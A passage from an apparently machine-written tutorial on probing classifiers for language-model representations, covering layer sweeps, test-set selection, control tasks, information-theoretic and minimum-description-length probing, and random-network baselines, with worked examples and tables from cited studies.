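The intent sentences average (4, 2) and the others (2, 2), so θ = (2, 0). The midpoint, (3, 2), scores 2 × 3 + 0 × 2 = 6, so the probe classifies a sentence as intent when 2x₁ − 6 is above zero. It classifies four of the six sentences correctly. It misses sentence A, which describes intent but is short, and sentence F, which does not describe intent but is long.

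Logistic regression starts in the same direction. If we subtract the midpoint from every point and set the weights to zero, every probability is 0.5. One step of gradient descent, the standard method for reducing J in small steps, then moves w to (0.5, 0), which is parallel to θ. A and F are now on the wrong side and have the largest errors, so they affect the next step most. That step moves w to roughly (0.59, −0.29), making the weight on x₂ negative. With λ = 0.01, training ends at about w = (2.35, −2.15) and, in the original coordinates, b = −2.76. The probe has learned to subtract most of the effect of length, and it classifies all six sentences correctly.

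Yet θ better describes how intent changes the vector, since intent changes x₁ and leaves x₂ alone. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark raise this as a weakness of logistic regression, because the direction that best separates the classes can differ from the one along which the model represents the property. In their tests on true and false statements, difference-of-means probes were about as accurate as logistic regression, and their directions had more influence on the model's outputs. A researcher who wants to detect intent should therefore probably start with logistic regression, and one who plans to alter the representation should also try the difference of means.

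### What a layer sweep can show

A layer sweep fits the same type of probe at every layer and plots the scores. The curve suggests which layers to read a property from, and researchers have often gone further and interpreted it as showing how the model processes language.

The best-known claim of this kind comes from *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019). Older language software first tagged parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, then worked out who did what to whom, and finally linked pronouns to the people or things they refer to. The paper reported that BERT's layers handle these tasks in the same order.

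They did not use an ordinary sweep, because information about a phrase may be spread over several layers. Instead, they gave a probe a weighted sum of all the layers,

h = γ(s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + s_Lh_L),

where the weights s are positive, add up to one and are learned along with the probe, and γ sets the overall scale. The "centre of gravity", 0 × s₀ + 1 × s₁ + … + L × s_L, is then the average layer that the probe relies on for a task.

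They also trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded the gain Δ from each added layer. The expected layer is

(1 × Δ₁ + 2 × Δ₂ + … + L × Δ_L) / (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_L).

If F1 is 60 with layer 0 alone, 80 once layer 1 is added, and 90 from layer 2 onwards, the gains are 20 and 10. The expected layer is then (1 × 20 + 2 × 10)/30, or about 1.3.

On the 24-layer version of BERT, both measures ranked parts of speech earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference (the linking of pronouns). But the measures differed on which layers mattered most. For many tasks, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to examples that can be solved using shallow clues. This makes the expected layer hard to interpret,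 since a task may have a low expected layer simply because its dataset contains many easy sentences.

The order also holds only on average, and in a particular sentence a later stage of the supposed pipeline can come before an earlier one. In a sentence about someone who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto a city. They changed the label to an organisation, the sports team, after they identified Toronto as the thing being smoked.

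Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined this evidence in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* and concluded that it does not firmly support a separation by layer. Using a probe that also took account of token positions, training rounds and random seeds, they found regularities stronger than those tied to depth.

Work on newer models supports part of the original picture. In the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, Acevedo and colleagues found similarity of meaning most clearly in the central layers, while grammatical similarity stayed high throughout. Li and Subramani probed 25 models layer by layer and could predict English inflection, such as past tense or plural, with about 90 to 100% accuracy at nearly every layer. When accuracy varies so little, the layer that scores highest is largely a matter of chance. Comparing layers this way is useful for choosing where to put a probe, but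 it is weak evidence about the order in which a model processes information.

### Why the test set comes last

Suppose probes at 25 layers all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the researcher scores each on the same 100 test sentences. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 25 scores would on average be almost two standard deviations above the true accuracy, at about 79%. A researcher who reported that score would overstate the probe's accuracy by about nine points.

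In practice, probes on neighbouring layers make many of the same mistakes, so picking the best layer inflates the score less than it would if their mistakes were independent. But the search usually covers positions, pooling methods and penalties too, and each of these adds more chances for a lucky score. When the probe is chosen on the validation set, this luck inflates only the validation score, and the untouched test set gives a fair estimate of the chosen probe's performance.

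Lugoloobi and colleagues list validation and test scores for 19 combinations of model and dataset, and the test score is lower in 15. For one model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the score dropped from 0.921 to 0.629. Some of the drops may come from small or unusual test sets. That probably doesn't explain the drops on AMC, a set of competition problems with 2,975 test items, where scores fell by between 0.017 and 0.066 for all four models listed. The AMC validation set had only 160 problems, so chance could easily have raised the validation scores.

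### Why linear probes are the default

Linear probes are quick and reliable to train, and their weights form a direction that researchers can compare with other directions or use to change the model. They can do little computation of their own, which matters when deciding how powerful a probe should be, and they often do at least as well as the alternatives. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), logistic regression and another linear method were the most accurate at telling true statements from false ones, ahead of a non-linear network.

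It is still odd that something so simple works on a network full of non-linear steps. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the transformer's design explains it. The model's last step, which turns the final vector h into a score for every possible next token, is linear. So is the step by which attention copies information from one token to another. Suppose the model passes on some feature, such as "this text is about France", through one of these steps. Then there is a fixed set of weights w for which w · h depends only on the feature. If two texts have the same value of the feature, with vectors h₁ and h₂, then

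w · h₁ = w · h₂, so w · (h₁ − h₂) = 0.

The two vectors must match along w, but they may differ in any other respect. A linear probe that finds w can therefore read the feature in every context, whether the text names France or only mentions "the country of the Eiffel Tower".

The argument is sound within its scope, but it assumes much of what it concludes. Saurez and colleagues assume that a linear step can recover the feature, and deduce that the feature has a linear form. This explains why a probe can recover what the model itself extracts linearly, but it does not show that a charge-prediction model extracts intent that way. They also exclude features that work through non-linear gating, such as the matching process that determines which tokens a model attends to.

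Their own experiment shows that a linear probe can fail when the model has no linear reader. They trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, and replaced its linear output step with a small non-linear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same vectors reached only about 20%. In some repeat runs, the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded.

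Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, start from a hypothesis about structure instead. They propose that a network stores the sequence 2, 1, 7 as a sum of products, one for each pairing of a number with its position:

f₂ ⊗ r_first + f₁ ⊗ r_second + f₇ ⊗ r_third.

Here f stands for a number's vector, r for a position's vector, and ⊗ for multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other. Multiplying the sum by a vector u, chosen so that r_second · u = 1 and the other positions give 0, leaves only f₁, the vector of the number in second place. Because this operation is linear, a linear probe can do it. Zhang and McCoy built probes directly from the formula, and on number sequences and simple sentences these largely matched the accuracy of probes trained in the ordinary way.

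### What a low score can mean

A low score shows only that one kind of probe, trained on one dataset, failed at one place in the model. Tenney and colleagues warn that a pattern may be present even if their probe does not find it.

The probe may be reading the wrong position, like the intent probe that stops at "window". Lugoloobi and colleagues describe their probes as sensitive to position, so they searched the tokens between the end of the question and the start of the answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) adds that pooling can recover information that no single token retains. If one token gives a low score, it is therefore worth trying other tokens and pooling before drawing any conclusion about the model.

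Another possibility is that the probe has too little training data. The simplest check is to train it on a quarter of the examples, then half, then all of them. If the validation score is still rising with the full set, more examples would probably raise it further. High training accuracy doesn't rule out this problem, because long vectors make almost any labels easy to fit.

The model may also encode the property in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Zhang and McCoy trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers, and all of the networks did so perfectly. Each network wrote its answer from a vector summarising the input, so that vector had to identify every number and its position. Yet in two of the three network types, linear probes could not fully recover the numbers at some positions.

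To test for this, researchers fit a non-linear probe at the same layer and position and check whether it performs much better. The comparison depends on the quality of its data, and the study of predicted success is a warning about this. One model in the study was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort. The probes had to predict whether the most common of the model's five answers to a problem would be correct. At the highest effort, the linear probe had an average AUC of 0.64 and the non-linear probe 0.76. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning preserves the signal but makes it less linear.

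The separate results for the three test sets tell a different story.

| Test set | Problems | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.855 | 0.823 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.680 | 0.610 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.375 | 0.858 |
| Average | | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The linear probe did better on both large sets. The non-linear probe's whole advantage comes from AIME, a hard competition, where the model solved 28 of the 30 problems. The AUC there depends on only 56 pairs, each comparing one of the two failures with one of the 28 successes, so moving a single failure from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change the AUC by about 0.5. The probe also had few failures to learn from. The model solved 96.3% of the older AIME problems, so the 598 used for training probably included only about 22 failures.

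Another result in the same study counts against a hidden non-linear signal. When the probes had to predict the model's success rate on AMC problems, the linear probe's rank correlation with the true rate fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort, while the non-linear probe's correlation fell from 0.44 to 0.11.

With 2,975 test problems, the linear probe's decline on AMC is unlikely to be due to chance. One plausible explanation is that the probe reads the model's representations before the model starts to reason, when they don't yet contain the information needed to predict success. The longer the model reasons, the more its success may depend on steps that come after that point.

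## Checking that the probe did not learn the task by itself

A high score also needs checking, because the probe may have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation preserves the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. For example, vectors that only spelled out each word would contain no grammar, but a large probe trained on a million labelled words could learn to tag parts of speech from them.

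### Why a held-out test set is not enough

Even a linear probe can fit coin-toss labels if it has enough weights. Cover's theorem, which *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) restates, gives the chance that N weights are enough to fit P labelled vectors. If the vectors have no special alignment, the chance is

p = 2^(1−P) × [C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, N−1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two weights and four vectors, p is (1 + 3)/8, or one half. It is always one half when there are twice as many vectors as weights, so a probe with 4,096 weights has an even chance of fitting 8,192 coin tosses perfectly. Real labels are easier to fit. *RAPTOR* (2026) tested six datasets at 28 layers each, and a linear classifier fitted the training labels without a single error in 152 of the 168 cases.

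A held-out test set exposes this kind of memorising, because old coin tosses don't help to predict new ones. But many words, such as "said" in the tense task, appear in both the training and test sets, so a probe that has memorised each word's usual tag can do well on the test set without having learned any grammar.

### Building a control task

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much of this word-by-word memorising a probe can do. They used ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers, and the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags. Their procedure has five steps.

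1. List every distinct word in the dataset.
2. Draw one random tag for each word, with common tags drawn more often, as in the real data.
3. Replace the real tags with the random ones throughout the training and test data.
4. Train a fresh copy of the probe on the same vectors with the same settings.
5. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

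The tags in this example are invented.

| Word | They | can | open | one | can |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | pronoun | modal verb | verb | number | noun |
| Random tag | adverb | adjective | noun | verb | adjective |

The word "can" always gets the same random tag, even though its real tag depends on the sentence. Grammar doesn't help the probe predict random tags, so it has to learn them one word at a time. It can only guess the tags of words that are missing from the training data. If 3% of the test words are new and the most common tag covers 13% of words, a probe that memorised every training word's tag and guessed the most common tag for new words would score 1 − 0.03 × 0.87, or 97.4%.

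The table shows the results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

(A rank of 10 forces the linear probe to squeeze each vector into ten numbers before choosing a tag.)

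On the real tags, the four probes are almost equally good. On the random tags, the network with 1,000 hidden units gets 92.8% right, so it could have reached much of its real score by memorising words. Cutting it to 10 units lowers its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12.2 points on the random ones, so nearly all the removed capacity was useful only for memorising.

Other ways of restraining the probe gave mixed results. Training on fewer sentences raised selectivity for part-of-speech tagging, as did a suitable penalty on the weights. Dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers to zero during training, was the most popular method at the time but did not reliably help. For a probe with two hidden layers, it lowered selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

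When selectivity is low, we can't tell from the score whether the probe memorised the tags or read them from the representation. Selectivity doesn't measure how much of the score comes from the representation. The linear probe's 71.2% on random tags doesn't mean that it memorised 71.2% of the real ones, since it may not have needed to. Barez and colleagues interpret high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property, which is true only in a limited sense. A probe that read only word endings would learn that words in "-ly" are usually adverbs. It would do fairly well on real tags and badly on random ones, so it would be selective without any sensitivity to context.

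The size of the gap also depends on the task. In a second experiment, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, as a subject depends on its verb. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A bilinear probe, which scores a pair of words by multiplying their vectors through a matrix of weights, reached 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, a selectivity of 6.6. (The paper's text gives 16.7, but in its table that figure belongs to the version with dropout.) A probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3% and 93.0%, a selectivity of −0.7. The 6.6 here is not comparable with the 26.0 on parts of speech, because three rules are easier to memorise than 45 tags and finding the right word is harder than tagging one.

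Sometimes the check overturns a result. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports non-linear probes on six language models for a task about the colours of objects. A probe was counted as correct if the answer was among its top ten guesses, and all six probes scored at least 0.82. But the task has only about eight colours, so a probe can do well by always listing the common ones. For one Llama model, the score was 0.824 with real labels and 0.882 with control labels. The control probes scored at least as high as the real ones on all six models, so without this comparison the researchers would have reported six false discoveries.

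### Two layers change places

Several studies had found that part-of-speech probes do slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second, which suggests that the first layer represents grammar better. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with linear probes and added the control task.

| ELMo layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
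| Second | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The first layer's probe scores 0.6 points higher on accuracy, but the second layer's probe scores 5.4 points higher on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer, which is closer to the original word vectors, makes it easier to tell which word is present. Its probe can then use the word's identity, while the second layer's probe has to rely more on something like a part of speech.

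This plausibly explains the small difference in accuracy, but it doesn't prove that the second layer represents grammar better. The reversal is also less general than the paper suggests. The paper describes the second layer as more selective with every probe, but its table lists the bilinear probe's selectivity on grammatical links as 6.7 for the first layer and 6.2 for the second.

### The case for the strongest probe

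Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the search for a suitably weak probe. They define the goal of probing as measuring mutual information, the amount that a representation R reveals about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before seeing the representation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average cross-entropy on new examples can't be lower than it, apart from sampling error. Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information. For English part-of-speech tags, H(T) was 3.61 bits and the best probe on BERT left 0.23, so BERT's vectors contain at least 3.38 bits of information about the tags. A weaker probe that left 0.50 would have given a lower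 bound of 3.11. The strongest probe gives the estimate closest to the truth, so on this view there is no reason to weaken it deliberately.

An awkward consequence of the argument is that BERT's vectors contain the same amount of information about grammar as the plain text, whatever BERT has learned, if no two sentences produce exactly the same vectors. The vectors can't contain more than the sentence does because of the data processing inequality, which Alain and Bengio had already applied to probes. They can't contain less because one could in principle recover the sentence from them.

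Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline, so they replaced random labels with control functions. A control function c leaves the labels alone and removes something from the representation, in their case the context. It replaces BERT's vector for a word with one that is the same in every sentence. The gain is the information lost in the exchange:

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R).

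One control used fastText, a set of ready-made word vectors. In English, the best probe on fastText left 0.39 bits of uncertainty about the tag, compared with 0.23 bits for BERT, so BERT's gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of H(T). The gain was positive in only five of eleven languages and never above 9%. In Turkish it was −0.13 bits. The true gain can't be negative, so this result must come from imperfect probes. For grammatical relations, which depend more on the rest of the sentence, the gain was positive in every language, with a maximum of about 12% in English. A 97% score on part-of-speech tags is therefore weak evidence that a model grasps context, since most words nearly always have the same tag.

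Pimentel and colleagues also object to penalising memory. Learning a language includes learning thousands of individual words, and a probe chosen for selectivity is bad at memorising them. Hewitt and Liang had noticed that their larger probe often took "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." for a plural proper noun, an error that their linear probe made less often. They suspected that the larger probe was combining two separate clues, "plural" and "proper noun", into a distinction of its own. Pimentel and colleagues argue instead that, because the larger probe was more accurate overall, an even better probe would give a truer picture.

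The two sides measure different things. The strongest probe is the right choice for measuring how much information is present, but that amount is the same for a trained model and for plain text. A claim about learning therefore has to concern how easily a probe can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that future work define ease of extraction properly. Until then, researchers can at least report results for probes of several sizes.

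Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the original worry and argue that the two controls are nearly the same. They split a probe's cross-entropy into three parts:

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL.

The KL divergence measures how far the probe's predictions are from the best possible ones. Cross-entropy can be low because the representation is informative or because the probe has learned the task well, an ambiguity that Hewitt and Liang described. Subtracting a control result removes part of the KL term. Zhu and Rudzicz show that if both methods use cross-entropy, their remaining errors differ only by terms that don't affect the choice of probe.

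Their experiments support this less firmly. They trained probes with over 10,000 combinations of settings and ranked them by each criterion. The rank correlations between selectivity and gain were 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because the correlations are similar to those between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion. But those correlations are also below 0.18, so in practice the choice of criterion can easily change which probe ranks first.

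### Measuring how hard the labels are to learn

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a way to measure how easily a probe can extract labels from representations. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, a good code needs −log₂ p bits to send it, so a confident correct prediction takes almost no bits. But Bob also needs the probe, and a complicated probe takes many bits to send.

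The online code avoids sending the probe at all. Alice sends a first block of labels without any compression. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, use them to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With n labels of K kinds, and blocks that end at t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_(i+1)),

where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1 and p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i labels.

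This example uses 800 words, each labelled as a noun or not, and a control version in which each distinct word gets one random yes-or-no label. For simplicity, the probe gives every correct label in a block the same probability. The numbers are invented.

| Words sent | Probability, real labels | Bits | Probability, random labels | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.80 | 32 | 0.50 | 100 |
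| 201–400 | 0.90 | 30 | 0.60 | 147 |
| 401–800 | 0.95 | 30 | 0.80 | 129 |
| Total | | 192 | | 476 |

Suppose a probe trained on all 800 words gives the correct labels a probability of 0.97 in both versions. Accuracy on these words would then be the same, and either set of labels would take only 35 bits to send if Bob already had the final probe. The rest of the online code, 157 bits for the real labels and 441 for the random ones, is needed because Bob's probe has to learn the labels as they arrive. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls these extra bits the regret. The real labels need fewer of them because a rule learned from a few words also works for others, while each random label has to be learned separately.

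Voita and Titov applied the method to Hewitt and Liang's data, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 here is the word vectors that ELMo produces before it uses any context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
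| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, so its selectivity is negative. But the code for the real tags is much shorter, which means the probe needed far fewer examples to learn them. The code was shorter for the real tags in all ten probe designs tested, while accuracy at layer 0 was higher on the random tags in eight of them.

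The code lengths also clarify the dispute over ELMo's layers. As with selectivity, the second layer has the larger gap between real and random tags, but only because the random tags are much harder to learn from it. The real tags are slightly easier to learn from the first layer. The second layer seems to make individual words harder to identify without making parts of speech easier to predict.

Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights, using fewer bits for those that don't need to be precise. Training this probe also removes units it doesn't need. At the network's first layer, the probe kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. The two codes gave similar results. The online code is easier to use because it needs only an ordinary probe, trained several times on growing portions of the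 data.

A short code may also be related to the model's behaviour. Belinkov cites a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues in which models were more likely to make predictions consistent with a property when the code for that property was short. But code length still depends on the probe's design and training, and it cannot show why the labels were easy to predict. In the theft example, for instance, the two adverbs would give the intent labels a very short code.

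### Random labels also depend on the representation

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe itself can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They compared two ordinary probes with a prompting method, which puts trainable vectors in front of the text and has the model itself output the tag. They then reset GPT-2's weights to random values and trained the probes and the prompt vectors again.

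| Method | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Random tags, weights reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 35.8% |
| Non-linear probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 7.7% |

Prompting has the worst selectivity of the three methods. But when the model's weights were reset, prompting scored only 13.1% on the real tags, barely more than the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, so it can learn very little without the pretrained weights. All three methods also did much worse on the random tags after the reset, although the probes themselves had not changed, so pretraining had evidently made the random tags easier to learn.

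A probe's accuracy on random tags depends partly on the representation. The probe must learn the arbitrary list of words and tags, which no representation contains, but it must also identify each word from its vector, and some representations make that easier than others. In Hewitt and Liang's results, the same linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags at one ELMo layer and 65.2% at the next. Selectivity is therefore most useful for comparing probes trained on the same vectors. Between layers or models, a difference in selectivity may reflect how well the vectors identify words. Zhu and Rudzicz's derivation has the same problem because it treats the random labels as independent of the representation. This is harmless when the vectors are fixed, but it could make a comparison between models misleading.

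### Labels on sentences and reasoning steps

Control tasks work for parts of speech because words recur, so a probe can reuse the random label it memorised for a word. Most sentences appear only once, and memorising a random label for one doesn't help the probe predict the label of another. The control probe therefore scores at chance on new sentences however much it can memorise, and selectivity becomes accuracy minus chance. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question in a visual test a random answer from A to D and reports selectivity above 25 points for one position in the model and below 10 for another. If no question appears in both the training and test data, this control tells us little beyond the 25% chance of guessing correctly.

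In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) used different baselines for different tasks. For parts of speech in six languages, they gave each word a random tag, and selectivity was positive at every layer in every language except Igbo. They saw no obvious way to extend this to names, which can be several words long, or to the topic of a news article. For those tasks, they compared each model with a network that had random weights.

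Another approach is to identify what does recur and assign it random values. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, probed for how common a word is after the one or two words before it. The true value depends on the whole pair or triple of words, so their control task gives each pair or triple its own random value.

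In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) designed controls for steps in a model's written reasoning. They had two language models work through questions from 25 tasks and saved the vector representing each token in the reasoning. They then inserted each vector into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. If the model answered correctly, they labelled the vector "recovering", and otherwise "failed". They trained a linear probe to predict this label from the vector alone and tested it on questions not used in training.

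Vectors from early in the reasoning rescue the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore score well by estimating how far along the reasoning is, without detecting anything about the solution. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls around position:

- The origin control gives all vectors at the same position one fixed random label. A probe can predict it only by working out the position.
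- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, which come from different questions. Each position keeps its true success rate, but the label no longer has anything to do with the particular vector.

The table gives averages over the 25 tasks, with selectivity computed before rounding. Selectivity here is a difference in AUC, not accuracy.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
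|---|---|---|
| AUC, real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| AUC, origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Selectivity, origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| AUC, within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity, within-position control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The origin control scores above 0.5, so the vectors contain some information about position. But knowing the success rate at each position raises the AUC only to about 0.55, so position can't explain most of the real score. The weakest result was for Qwen on a set of questions about causes, with an AUC of 0.524 and slightly negative selectivity against the origin control.

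A probe could beat both controls just by recognising easy questions. Some questions probably have many more recovering vectors than others, and the within-position shuffle mixes labels across questions. Shuffling the labels within each question would test for this.

### Choosing a control

The right control depends on what could recur between the training and test data.

| What the label describes | What a probe could memorise | Suitable control |
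|---|---|---|
| A word | the usual label of each word | one random label per word |
| A sequence of two or three words | the value for each sequence | one random value per sequence |
| A link between two words | where each word usually attaches | one random attachment rule per word |
| A name of several words | the usual type of each name | a network with random weights |
| A whole sentence | features of the document it comes from | whole documents held out, and a network with random weights |
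| A step in a sequence | how common the label is at each position | one random label per position, and labels shuffled within positions |

For word labels, the researcher can also keep the test words out of the training data, as Conneau and colleagues did with verbs. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) does this for probes that count the letters in a word. At most layers, the probes were still right more than 80% of the time on words and tokens that were not in their training data, so they can't have memorised the answers.

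Intent labels in court judgments need their own control. Sentences rarely recur, but charges and the standard parts of a judgment do, and intent may be more common in some of these than in others. The researcher can shuffle the intent labels among sentences from the same part of judgments on the same charge. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn only how common intent is in each group. If a probe trained on the real labels scores higher, the improvement must come from differences between sentences within a group.

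## Checking whether training produced the encoding

Saying that a model learned a skill implies that training changed it, so the researcher needs a comparison network that lacks the training in question. The researcher fits a separate probe of the same kind to each network, using the same labelled examples. The difference between the probes' scores estimates what the training added. The right comparison network depends on the claim.

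| Comparison network | What a higher score in the trained model suggests |
|---|---|
| same architecture, all weights random | some part of training made the property easier to decode |
| random layers on top of trained word vectors | training the layers added something to the word vectors |
| base model | the later, task-specific training contributed |
| earlier checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) | the property became easier to decode after that point |
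| same architecture, trained on a control dataset | the property's usefulness for the task contributed |

Suppose probes for intent score 71% on a network with random weights, 88% on the base model and 89% on the same model after training to predict criminal charges. Pretraining accounts for 17 of the 18 points gained over random weights. The result supports the claim that language models learn something related to intent from ordinary text, but it gives little support to the claim that predicting charges teaches a model about intent.

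### What untrained networks already encode

Conneau and colleagues ran their ten probing tasks on both trained sentence encoders and encoders with random weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent for their BiLSTM-max encoder, a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions and uses max pooling.

| Representation | Tense | Swapped words | Odd man out | Tree depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
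| Average of the word vectors | 89.1 | 50.8 | 54.2 | 37.1 |
| BiLSTM-max, untrained | 89.2 | 70.6 | 73.3 | 46.2 |
| BiLSTM-max, trained on inference | 86.7 | 65.1 | 62.1 | 41.6 |
| BiLSTM-max, trained on English–German translation | 90.5 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 52.3 |

Inference here means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The untrained encoder beat the inference-trained one on all ten tasks. Training on inference lowered the tense score to 86.7%, but without the untrained encoder's score for comparison, that result might be mistaken for evidence that the training taught the network about tense.

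Only the encoder's layers were untrained. Every encoder received ready-made word vectors from fastText, and averaging those vectors already gives 89.1% on tense. The random layers mostly add a trace of word order, because they multiply the vectors by the same random matrix repeatedly as they move along the sentence. That helps to detect swapped words, where an average is no better than guessing. Conneau and colleagues found the 73.3% on the odd-man-out task harder to explain, since the replaced word can be anywhere in the sentence. The probe on the untrained encoder labelled 83% of a sample of sentences as altered, while people accepted 62% of them as intact, so it was evidently not judging sentences the way people do.

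Random layers can also destroy information. An untrained convolutional network scored only 78.2% on tense, and training it to translate into German raised this to 90.4%. The trained network scored only 1.3 points higher than the average of its own input word vectors, so most of the 12-point gain came from recovering information that the random layers had scrambled. The word vectors and the random network are therefore worth reporting as separate baselines.

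In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) randomised the word vectors too. They probed for parts of speech and for supertags, 1,327 detailed labels for how a word combines with its neighbours. They also varied how much labelled data the probe received. The table compares the first recurrent layer of an untrained network with that of a language model trained on 63 million sentences. The baseline always gives a word its most common label in the probe's training data.

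| Labels | Share of probe data | Baseline | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| Parts of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.0 |
| Parts of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
| Supertags | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

When the probe is trained on all the data, training the network seems to add only three points of accuracy on parts of speech. When the probe gets 1% of the data, training the network adds 20 points, and the untrained network falls below the baseline. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a random network's hidden states preserve the identities of neighbouring words, and that a probe with enough examples memorises which combinations of words go with which tag. To test this, they trained classifiers to identify a nearby word from a hidden state. The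 classifiers did better with the untrained networks than with any trained one. Training had made neighbouring words harder to identify but grammar easier to extract, which is good evidence that the language model had learned some grammar.

A comparison with an untrained network should include a run that trains the probe on only a few labelled examples. Voita and Titov's code length would capture the same difference between the trained and untrained networks.

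The untrained network's results also cast doubt on some layer sweeps. Its first layer scored higher on parts of speech than its second (93.7% versus 90.5%), as earlier researchers had found in trained translation models. Running the same sweep on a randomly initialized copy of the network shows how much of the variation in accuracy across layers comes from the architecture.

### Random networks in recent work

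In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), a study of a network that designs molecules, a probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy. Probes for molecular size and weight scored slightly higher on the untrained copy. The paper concludes that the scores reflect the architecture and input format, and are not evidence that the network learned chemistry.

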